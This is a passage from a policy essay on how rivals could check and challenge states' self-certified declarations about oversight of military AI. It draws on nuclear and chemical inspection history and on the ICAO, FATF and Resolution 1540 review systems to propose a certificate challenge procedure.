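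Inspectors wiped the insides of the sealed boxes in which technicians had handled the plutonium and sent the samples to laboratories. Plutonium-241 slowly turns into another element, americium. Separation removes the americium, so the amount in a sample shows how long ago the plutonium was separated. Plutonium-241 has a half-life of about 14 years, so there are roughly 5 atoms of americium for every 100 of plutonium-241 after one year, 10 after two and 16 after three. A single separation should have left samples of a single age, but the results pointed to separations in 1989, 1990 and 1991.

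The plutonium did not match the waste either. Hans Blix, then head of the IAEA, told the Security Council that they were like "two gloves which don't match" (IAEA, 1993). If both samples were genuine, there had to be more waste and more plutonium somewhere.

Waste is much harder to hide than plutonium. A few kilograms of plutonium is about the size of a fist, but Blix estimated that separating each kilogram produces about 200 cubic metres of waste. American satellite pictures showed two likely waste stores near the plant. North Korea had covered one with earth and planted trees on it. The other was a two-storey building whose lower floor was hidden behind banks of soil. Inspectors who visited it in September 1992, before they saw the pictures, noticed only one storey.

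North Korea refused to let IAEA inspectors take samples at two sites because both were military. The agency replied that a site's military status did not exempt it from inspection when there was evidence of nuclear activity. In April 1993 the agency's board found North Korea in breach of its obligations, as the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) records. Under a certificate scheme for military AI, an international agency could not make the same argument, because the scheme would exempt military sites from international inspection from the start.

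The samples showed that the declaration was wrong, but the agency could not tell whether the undeclared plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms. Albright reported estimates of 6 to 13 kilograms. North Korea argued that old waste from the 1970s had contaminated the newer waste, and some officials thought this might explain a few of the discrepancies, though not the ages of the samples from the boxes.

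In spring 1994 North Korea unloaded its reactor so quickly that inspectors could no longer use the fuel rods to reconstruct the reactor's history. The IAEA's *Implementation of the Agreement between the Agency and the Democratic People's Republic* (1994) describes the loss as irreversible. The agency has had no access to the site since April 2009, according to a 2022 statement quoted by Hiroshima for Peace.

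### Syria's amendments

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus, and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Inspectors from the treaty's agency soon found traces of substances that Syria had not declared. Over the next decade Syria amended its declaration more than a dozen times to add facilities and activities it had left out, but the amendments did not resolve many of the inspectors' questions.

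Syria also kept using chemical weapons. In April 2017 sarin killed dozens of people in the town of Khan Shaykhun, and investigators found chemical markers that matched Syria's production method. After Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, the new authorities invited the inspectors in. By then more than 100 sites were under suspicion, several times as many as Assad had declared.

### A true account that outsiders confirmed

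On 24 March 1993, South Africa's president announced that the country had secretly built nuclear weapons and then dismantled them. It had completed six devices and part of a seventh. Outsiders had good reason to ask whether it had kept any, particularly because officials had already melted down the cores and destroyed most of the design documents.

The agency had been checking South Africa's uranium since 1991. Any uranium-235, the form needed for a bomb, that enters an enrichment plant must leave in the product or the waste, or stay inside as residue. If 1,000 kilograms went in and the records accounted for only 950, the missing 50 might be stuck in the pipes or might be in a bomb. South Africa's figures did not balance at first.

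The operators then opened their records. IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) reports that the team went through many thousands of them, including details of shutdowns and of chemical losses peculiar to the plant. The gap shrank until the inspectors considered it consistent with normal uncertainty. They also matched the numbers on surviving weapon parts to their manufacturing log books and visited every site they asked to see.

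Nobody had recorded how much natural and depleted uranium went into South Africa's weapons programme, because the staff thought of it as ordinary metal. Kelley (2023), in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament*, adds that South Africa had barred inspectors in advance from investigating its foreign suppliers, some of whom had broken sanctions, or its military delivery systems. Kelley, who took part in the inspections, judged that neither restriction prevented the inspectors from reaching a conclusion.

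This suggests that a ministry could refuse to show how a drone finds its targets and still convince a rival that it had reviewed the drone, provided the review records were complete and the visitors could choose which ones to read. But the International Atomic Energy Agency did not formally conclude that all of South Africa's nuclear material was accounted for until 2010. Its findings also did not cover the country's secret chemical and biological programme, and no international body verified that the programme had ended.

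### A disarmed state that was not believed

Iraq secretly destroyed many of its banned weapons in the summer of 1991, without inspectors present, so its later statements were very hard to confirm even when they were true. For example, Iraq said it had destroyed more than 1,000 bombs of one type, but inspectors could not account for about 500 of them because too little was left. Iraq also said it had lost 550 artillery shells filled with mustard gas.

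Kamel told the inspectors in 1995 that Iraq had destroyed its weapons. This was broadly right, but by then Iraq had lied so often that almost any missing item looked like a hidden one. In August 1998 Iraq demanded that UNSCOM either show that Iraq still had banned weapons or declare it disarmed. UNSCOM refused, because the Security Council had made Iraq responsible for full disclosure and Iraq controlled most of the evidence.

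Inspectors returned in late 2002 after four years away. According to Kelley, Iraq now cooperated extensively, and the IAEA thoroughly documented that the country had no nuclear programme. The United States and its allies invaded anyway in March 2003. Their search teams later found old chemical munitions but no active stockpiles.

Better records might not have prevented the war, since Washington had other reasons for wanting a new government in Baghdad, but they would have made the war harder to justify.

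A ministry could easily repeat Iraq's mistake with software. It might find that a unit has been using an unreviewed targeting model and, to correct this, delete the model and its logs. If a rival later learned that the model had existed, the ministry would have no evidence that the unit had stopped using it. Keeping a sealed copy of the model and records of its removal would be better, though these would not prove that the unit had no other copy.

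### Lies and bad records

All these declarations contained errors, including South Africa's records, so an error alone does not prove a lie. Blix told the Security Council that mistakes in such reports are common and normally disappear on closer investigation. South Africa and North Korea both started with nuclear figures that did not add up. South Africa answered with operating records, while North Korea provided few records and closed the sites that might have settled the matter.

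The direction of the errors can also help distinguish deception from honest mistakes. UNSCOM noticed that the gaps in Iraq's draft biological declaration of July 1995 tended to hide either weapons or links to the military. Suppose an analyst finds 12 errors in the ministry's certificate, and 11 of them make the ministry look better. If honest errors were equally likely to go either way, the chance of at least 11 out of 12 favoring the ministry would be about 0.3%.

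That figure somewhat exaggerates the case against the ministry. Clerks are more likely to leave out a real system than to invent one, so honest mistakes will tend to make a certificate list too few systems. The analyst should be more suspicious if the missing systems are the most sensitive ones.

The timing of disclosures is a third clue. For most of the period before Kamel left, Iraq gave new information on its missiles only when the inspectors clearly had it from another source. A ministry that reports its own mistake before anyone asks seems more trustworthy, although it may have heard that a leak was coming.

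### How the lies came out

The table shows how each means of exposure contributed in the Soviet, Iraqi, North Korean and Syrian cases.

| Means of exposure | What it contributed | Did it need access to the country? |
|---|---|---|
| Defectors | Pasechnik described the Soviet programme, and Kamel's flight prompted Iraq to confess | No |
| Intelligence | Long-standing suspicion of the Soviet Union, and pictures of North Korea's hidden waste sites | No |
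| Physical samples | The age of North Korea's plutonium, and traces of undeclared chemicals in Syria | Yes |
| Documents | The true scale of Iraq's VX programme | Yes |
| Purchases | Iraq's missing growth medium | Partly, because suppliers knew the sales but inspectors had to check the use |
| Inconsistencies | Conflicts between successive Iraqi and Syrian accounts, and between North Korea's plutonium and its waste | Usually, because outsiders needed something to compare |

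In three of the four cases, all but the Soviet Union, exposure depended on access that self-certification would deny. Iraq is the least clear of the three because its suppliers and Kamel were both outside the country, but without inspectors in Baghdad nobody could have measured what was missing or collected the documents.

The methods of exposing false declarations worked best in combination. When North Korea complained that the International Atomic Energy Agency was using another country's intelligence, the agency could answer that its own samples had already given it reason to doubt the declaration, and that it used the pictures only to decide where to look next. A body that receives certificates would have no samples of its own, so it would have to take a member's intelligence on trust or ignore it.

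Access also seems to have exposed false declarations sooner. Samples cast doubt on North Korea's declaration in about two months, whereas the West waited more than 14 years for a well-placed Soviet defector. Two cases don't establish a rule, and Iraq kept up its deception for four years with inspectors in the country. But if the difference is typical, a scheme without access would give a violator many more years to benefit from a false declaration.

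Defectors can also mislead. An Iraqi engineer code-named Curveball told German intelligence that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories, and the United States presented his claim to the Security Council in February 2003. He later admitted he had made it up.

### What could expose a false AI certificate

Insiders are probably the best source on oversight, because they know what reviewers and commanders actually do. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 quoted six intelligence officers about Lavender, an AI program that marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. One described spending about 20 seconds on each target. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and said its analysts had to check each target independently. Outsiders could not settle the dispute without the records, but they learned far more from the officers than they could have from any published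 rule.

At least in open societies, engineers at private companies can also usually change jobs or speak to a journalist more easily than a Soviet scientist could. An analyst may therefore hear a great deal about violations in an open country and very little about worse ones in a closed country.

**Suppliers.** Chip makers, cloud companies and manufacturers of drone parts know what they have sold, as the sellers of growth medium did. But their records would be harder to interpret, because every chip has more than one use. According to the United Nations, the only use for choline in Iraq's programme was making VX, so 65 tonnes of it were very damaging evidence.

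Suppose suppliers report selling the ministry 10,000 AI chips, and the ministry certifies that its only large training run used 2,000 of them for 30 days. That run accounts for less than 2% of the computing all 10,000 chips could do in a year. The remaining capacity might have been used to train a forbidden model or run approved ones, or it might have sat idle. Unlike growth medium, chips are not consumed by use, so counting them does not reveal what they were used for.

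**Power records.** Electricity use is AI's closest equivalent to nuclear waste as evidence of undeclared activity, because large-scale computing needs a lot of power and the resulting heat is hard to hide. Grid data and satellite images could expose a large undeclared data centre. They would not reveal a small targeting program that runs on a drone's own processor, or show whether anyone had tested it.

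A drone captured in battle may contain the software that a ministry denied having. But evidence from combat can be ambiguous. In 2021 a UN panel on Libya reported that forces there had used weapons, including the Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone, that could attack without a data link to an operator. It is still unclear whether any of these drones chose its own target. Wreckage can show what a weapon was able to do, but usually not whether an officer approved the attack. It also becomes available only after fighting has started, which is too late to help a rival avoid the war.

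A rival that breaks into the ministry's network could copy the review files, including those the ministry would never show a visitor. The rival would probably not publish them, because the ministry would then find and close the way in. The ministry might also treat the intrusion as preparation for an attack.

Stolen files can also be false. The United States ended its biological weapons programme in 1969, but until 1971 American agencies used a double agent to tell the Soviet Union that it was continuing in secret. Leitenberg concludes that this did not affect the Soviet decision to expand its own programme, but it was reckless to contradict a true declaration. A defence ministry that plants false files to confuse foreign spies could similarly undermine its own certificate.

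### Intelligence on foreign AI governance

In NSPM-11, the White House orders the US director of national intelligence to prioritise collecting and analysing information on foreign AI technologies and their uses. The order also covers foreign "AI governance and policies that pose a threat" to American security, the economy or strategic competitiveness. The secretary of state must develop a strategy for working with allies on these threats and sharing findings where appropriate.

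The order does not mention checking other states' declarations, and its wording leaves the priorities open. It would clearly cover a secret Chinese rule that let commanders skip testing, but it might also cover a European regulation that burdened American companies. Still, analysts who had studied a foreign army's real procedures would be best placed to compare them with a certificate, and a violator would have to allow for that possibility. In terms of the ministry's example, this raises the chance of detection without any inspection.

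Most other states would benefit only if Washington told them what it had found. Washington would often have to withhold the evidence to protect its sources, and governments that remember the claims about Iraq may not accept a conclusion without evidence. A state that wants to judge certificates for itself would need to collect its own intelligence, which few can afford to do on the American scale.

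Spying on oversight could also make oversight worse. If the ministry expects foreign agencies to steal its review files, its reviewers may put less in writing, and a frank warning about a drone's weaknesses may never reach the commander who needs it. The ministry can reduce this danger by protecting its files better, but then the rival learns less from them.

### The lies nobody found

The four false declarations are known because they were exposed. Any that succeeded would still look true, so nobody can calculate from these cases how often false declarations are exposed; the total number could be five or forty.

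The same problem affects estimates of how long exposure takes. In the earlier example, a lie has a 5% chance of exposure each year and about a 40% chance over a decade. The average lie would last 20 years, but lies exposed in the first decade would last only about five on average. A historian who studied only those would badly underestimate how long a lie can survive.

Unusual events also helped expose the false declarations in the known cases. Iraq had lost a war and was under sanctions, Russia admitted the Soviet programme only after the Soviet Union had collapsed, and many of Syria's suspected sites became accessible only after its government fell. A stable, powerful state that certifies its military AI would probably face none of these pressures.

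## Reviewing, challenging and withdrawing a certificate

When a defector or a photograph casts doubt on a certificate, someone has to decide whether it remains valid. Three international systems already handle governments' reports on their own domestic rules. They differ mainly in whether outsiders test the reports and in what consequences the state faces for a bad result.

### Aviation: auditing the regulator

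National regulators license pilots and supervise airlines, and since 1999 the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, has audited the regulators. Each year it chooses which states to audit based on their earlier results, air traffic and progress in fixing known problems.

Teams of experts work through a standard list of questions. The edition used from 2022 to 2024 had 790, according to ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme*. A state's score is the percentage of applicable questions on which it is satisfactory. The auditors record a failure whenever they can't get enough evidence of compliance, so a state can't raise its score by withholding files. ICAO can check a new law or written procedure from its headquarters, but it usually has to visit the state to check what officials actually do.

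The average score at the end of 2024 was 68.67%. States averaged 78% on having the basic aviation law, 63% on supervising licence holders and 57% on resolving safety problems. Over the previous decade, average scores for laws, staffing and guidance rose by 9.6 points, but scores for putting them into practice rose by only about 3.7. A certificate that lists a ministry's rules would therefore probably make its oversight look better than it is.

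ICAO compared successive audits of the same states and found that scores rose in 50 cases, by an average of 21 points, and fell in 39, by an average of 15. Fatal accidents have become rarer since the audits began, although ICAO also credits better technology and other safety measures.

ICAO's main penalty is publicity. It declares a "significant safety concern" when a state lets someone keep using a licence or approval without meeting the minimum requirements, creating an immediate safety risk. ICAO first shares the concern with other governments on a secure website. If the state has not resolved it within 90 days, ICAO makes it public, according to Dawn's *Pakistan asked to resolve pilot licensing issue*.

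Thailand received a warning in March 2015 and a public red flag when the 90 days ran out, GantNews reported. The flag meant that the state's oversight was inadequate, not that anyone had found fault with a particular airline. ICAO can't ground aircraft, but other governments can refuse them, and Japan and South Korea stopped Thai airlines from adding flights. A public flag does not guarantee a quick fix. The safety concern about Haiti dated from December 2012, and ICAO's *Resolution of a Significant Safety Concern (SSC)* (2019) announced its end almost seven years later.

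None of this applies to air forces, because the Chicago Convention, the treaty that created ICAO, covers only civil aircraft. Article 3 excludes state aircraft, which include those used in military, customs and police services (United Nations, 1948). An air force could therefore fly untested drones without changing its country's score.

ICAO's separate audits of airport and airline security are a closer precedent for secret work, because releasing the full results would help attackers. Member states see only two charts on a secure website, according to ICAO's *Limited Transparency and Significant Security Concerns*. One shows how far a state has put its security oversight into practice, and the other shows how well it complies with the security standards. A military body could disclose as little, as long as someone had seen the evidence behind the charts.

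### Money laundering: evaluation by peers

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) relies on other governments' officials to evaluate a country. The country answers a questionnaire at least seven months before a visit, and other countries can report on how well it cooperates with them. A team of five or six, mostly from member governments, then visits and writes a report. Reviewers from other countries check the draft before the full membership discusses it. Under the procedures for the current round, first published in FATF (2022), the country bears the burden of proof but can redact documents where necessary.

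The assessors separately grade technical compliance, which is whether the necessary laws and institutions exist, and effectiveness, which is whether they produce results. Technical compliance now exceeds 75% in all the FATF's major areas of work, according to NGM, an Australian website. But in the previous round, only 43% of FATF countries and 14% of the members of its regional partner bodies reached a high or substantial level of effectiveness, according to the trade publication AML Intelligence. These figures aren't directly comparable, but like ICAO's scores they suggest that states find it easier to write rules than to apply them. An assessor could quickly grade the text of Directive 3000.09, but would need the Pentagon's review files to grade its effect.

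Countries normally have three years to fix the main problems. Those with the worst results generally get one year of observation. If they have not done enough by then, the FATF draws up an action plan with them and adds them to a public list, usually called the grey list. A country that won't allow timely publication of its evaluation can also face this review.

FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026) listed 22 places in June. Four came off the list on 30 October, as Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026) reported. A country can leave the list only after at least five people visit, normally for two days, to check that its reforms are in place and likely to last.

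A second list, for countries the FATF considers high-risk, contains Iran, North Korea and Myanmar. The FATF asks governments to apply countermeasures against Iran and North Korea, and to make extra checks on business with Myanmar. The FATF has no power over banks, but the US Treasury's financial crimes office tells American institutions to take the lists into account. Moving money can therefore become slower and more expensive for a listed country.

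Two features of the FATF procedures would be useful for military AI. First, if a country repeals or replaces an important part of its law, the members can order a new assessment without waiting for the next round. Second, only measures already in force count, with a narrow exception for laws about to take effect, so a government can't keep its grade by promising to replace a law it has repealed.

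The FATF system has two weaknesses that a military body would probably share. AML Intelligence points out that in small countries, the officials who must fix the problems often must also write the progress reports. The FATF also needs consensus to change a country's status, so a few members can protect an ally. It suspended Russia's membership in February 2023, a year after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, but Russia was on neither of its lists in June 2026.

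### Resolution 1540: reports without tests

In April 2004 the UN Security Council adopted resolution 1540, which obliges every state to have laws and controls that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other non-state groups. The resolution called on states to report within six months on what they had done. A committee of the Council's members receives the reports. Its experts enter the measures in a standard table but do not inspect anything or grade the results.

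Each state chooses the format and contents of its report, with no required template, according to the 1540 Committee's *Guidelines for Reporting*. The committee publishes reports and offers help, but has no penalty for a bad report or a missing one. It writes to states that have not filed and arranges meetings with them.

By October 2025, 185 of the UN's 193 members (96%) had submitted at least one report under Resolution 1540, compared with 39% that reported to the UN arms register that year (1540 Committee, 2025). The resolution is binding, which probably helped, and a state needs only one report in 21 years to be counted, whereas reports to the register are due every year. The high figure shows that nearly all governments will send something when the Security Council asks, but it doesn't measure whether their border guards check any cargo.

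The reports are still useful, because a state that describes its gaps is easier to help. In 2024 the committee handled 33 requests for assistance from 24 states, according to the United Nations. But even this modest work depends on the great powers. The committee had no chair for 2026 when the Council held its annual briefing in March, so the United States gave the briefing as that month's Council president, as UNODA's *1540er* (2026) records. The committee's group of experts has also had vacancies. A certification body could stall in the same way if its staff needed the approval of rival powers.

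### Why the penalties may not reach an army

Unlike the 1540 committee, ICAO and the FATF send outsiders to check what a state reports about itself. Their penalties work because a state's airlines and banks need access to foreign airports and banks.

An army that builds its own targeting software does not depend on access abroad for it, but other armed forces do depend on such access. They import drones and chips, train in allied countries and fly over other states' territory, which requires permission under the Chicago Convention. Suppliers and allies could require a valid certificate for this access. Losing it would hurt a state that buys most of its drones abroad but would have little effect on the United States or China, whose certificates matter most to each other.

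Great powers value information about their rivals, so the body could punish a violator by barring it from questioning other members or reading their answers. An army that knows less about its rivals may be more nervous, so the penalty should not extend to hotlines or incident reports. A rival can also threaten to end its own restraint, which is probably the only penalty that would worry a large military much.

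### A procedure for military AI

The procedure in the table borrows from all three systems. It assumes a small secretariat, a yearly meeting of members and no right to inspect. The numbers are starting points for negotiation.

| Step | Choice | Sign that it is failing |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | The minister signs, and the head of the review office confirms the facts. | The head of the office stops signing, or can't answer simple questions. |
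| Fixed questions | Every state answers the same 30 questions, revised every three years. | Nearly every state answers yes to everything. |
| Notice of changes | A state has 30 days to report a change to any rule it cited. | Members first hear of changes from the press. |
| Peer questions | Each member can ask every other member three questions a year, and answers are due in 60 days. | The answers only repeat the certificate. |
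| Challenge | Three experts from uninvolved states have 90 days to weigh the evidence. | Nobody brings a challenge, or almost every case ends without a finding. |
| Suspension | It is automatic for a lapsed rule or missed deadline, and needs a two-thirds vote for a false statement. | Only weak states lose certificates. |
| End of restraint | A rival can suspend its own matching restraint after 30 days' notice. | States give notice before they have asked any questions. |

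A minister's signature commits the government and gives a legislature someone to question. But a leader may not know whether the certificate is true, as the Soviet biological programme showed. The head of the review office is better informed, and would have to lie personally by signing if the minister wanted a false certificate. To protect that person from foreign spies, the public copy could give only their job title.

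Fixed questions let an analyst compare one year with the next, and make a missing answer obvious. But ministries will learn to write rules that satisfy the questions, and a list can go out of date quickly in a field like AI. Revising it every year would keep it current but prevent comparison between years, so revising it every three years seems a reasonable compromise. ICAO gave states more than eight months to prepare for its latest questions.

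The duty to report changes needs a firm deadline. Parties to the Arms Trade Treaty must report new control measures "when appropriate", and *Status of Reporting* (Nijs, 2026) lists only eight updates to 94 initial reports by August 2026. More rules than that probably changed in over a decade. A rival that has given up a weapon because of a rule needs to know when the rule no longer applies, even if a ministry has a fair concern in wartime that the date of a secret change could reveal its plans. The notice would not have to include the new text.

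Rival states are good at finding weak claims in a certificate, which is the main reason to let them ask questions. They will also use questions to seek secrets, so the body could limit questions to what the certificate covers and let a ministry refuse to answer on a short list of grounds, much as the Vienna Document does with visits. Giving each pair of states its own quota prevents the certified state's allies from using up its rivals' share with easy questions.

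The hardest choice in designing a challenge process is who has to prove what. The FATF puts the burden on the country, which works because a country can usually produce its laws and case files. Iraq, by contrast, could not prove in 2002 that it had no hidden weapons. A ministry should therefore have to prove anything it claims to have records of, such as its review of a particular drone, but a rival that alleges a secret weapon should have to produce some evidence. This rule spares honest states from having to prove that a weapon doesn't exist, but it also protects violators that hide their weapons well.

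Automatic suspension is hard for a powerful state to block, but it will sometimes penalize a state for a clerical error. A vote allows for judgment, but politics can influence the result. The procedure uses each where it does less harm. Suspension is automatic when a state misses a deadline, because anyone can verify that, and goes to a vote when a minister is accused of lying, because someone must weigh the evidence. The accused state and its challenger would not vote.

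### Lapsed and false certificates

A certificate that has gone out of date should be penalised differently from one that was false when the minister signed it. Suppose a ministry would lose 5 points of standing by admitting a rule change. It would lose 40 if it hid the change and was found out, and it puts the chance of that at 10%. Its expected loss from hiding the change is 4 points, so it will hide it. If it would lose only 2 points by admitting the change, it will report it.

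The body should therefore mark the affected line as lapsed, without blame, and restore it when the state cites a new rule that is in force. If a state gives notice late, the body might suspend the whole certificate for six months. For a deliberate falsehood, the body could publish the panel's finding, withdraw the certificate for at least two years and cut off the state's access to other members' answers. It could also require an outside check before accepting another certificate.

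A state would lose almost nothing by knowingly filing a false certificate if it could file a corrected one the next day. This is a reason against lighter penalties, even though a state facing a two-year ban may leave the scheme.

### A public policy becomes secret

Suppose the ministry certifies that senior officials review every autonomous weapon before it enters service, and cites a public policy from 2024. A rival state has held back an autonomous drone of its own partly because of that assurance. On 1 March the government replaces the policy with a classified one.

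The ministry sends its notice on 31 March, the last permitted day. The secretariat can establish when the old policy ended and who signed the new one, and it marks the line as lapsed. It can't tell whether the new policy is looser, or is stricter and contains details that would help an enemy.

If the ministry had kept quiet and left the old policy on its website, the secretariat would have noticed nothing. The certificate would have stayed valid until someone leaked the change or a foreign intelligence service chose to reveal it.

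In April the rival asks whether senior officials still review every autonomous weapon, whether the new policy contains exceptions that the old one did not, and how many weapons have entered service without review since 1 March. In early June the ministry replies that senior officials still review every weapon and that none has entered service without review since that date. It cites secrecy in refusing to say whether there are new exceptions. The secretariat can now record a specific claim, with a minister's name on it, that someone could later prove false, but it still has no evidence that the claim is true. The refusal is hard to interpret because a list of exceptions might in fact tell an enemy which weapons to expect.

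The rival then brings a challenge, submitting photographs from May of a drone it had not seen before and arguing that nobody reviewed it. The panel can ask for the drone's review file. If the ministry sealed the file with a hash in February, the panel can confirm that the file is older than the new policy. That answers the complaint about this drone fairly well, but it does not show whether any other drone was reviewed.

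The panel would have to read the new policy to learn whether the rule survives. The ministry could let the three experts read it in a guarded room, without phones or copies, and report only whether it still requires senior review and whether the exceptions have grown. This would reveal very little about any weapon, but outsiders would have checked the certificate, which a state that chose self-certification may have wanted to avoid. Even a favourable report would cover only the policy's text, which the government could replace again the following week.

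If the ministry refuses, the panel reports in September that it could not establish whether the general rule still exists, although the drone in the photographs had a review file. The line stays lapsed. There is no vote on a false certificate, because there is no evidence that the minister lied. If the body follows the FATF and counts only what is in force, a promise to publish a summary next year would not restore the line.

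The procedure has now gone as far as it can, and the rival has to decide for itself whether to keep relying on the certificate. Suppose it was 93% confident in February that the ministry reviewed its weapons. It thinks there is a 20% chance that a government that kept the reviews would have made the policy secret and refused to show it, and a 60% chance that a government that dropped them would have done so. Its confidence should fall to about 82%. The rival still thinks the ministry is probably keeping its word, but its confidence is now below the 90% it needed to rely on the certificate.

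It could respond by giving 30 days' notice and resuming tests of its own drone without putting any into service. This limits the harm if it has misjudged the ministry, and gives the ministry time to reconsider the reading room. The main danger is that the ministry treats the tests as proof of hostile intent and drops its reviews. A longer notice period would give both governments more time to talk, but it would also lengthen the ministry's head start if the ministry has abandoned its reviews.
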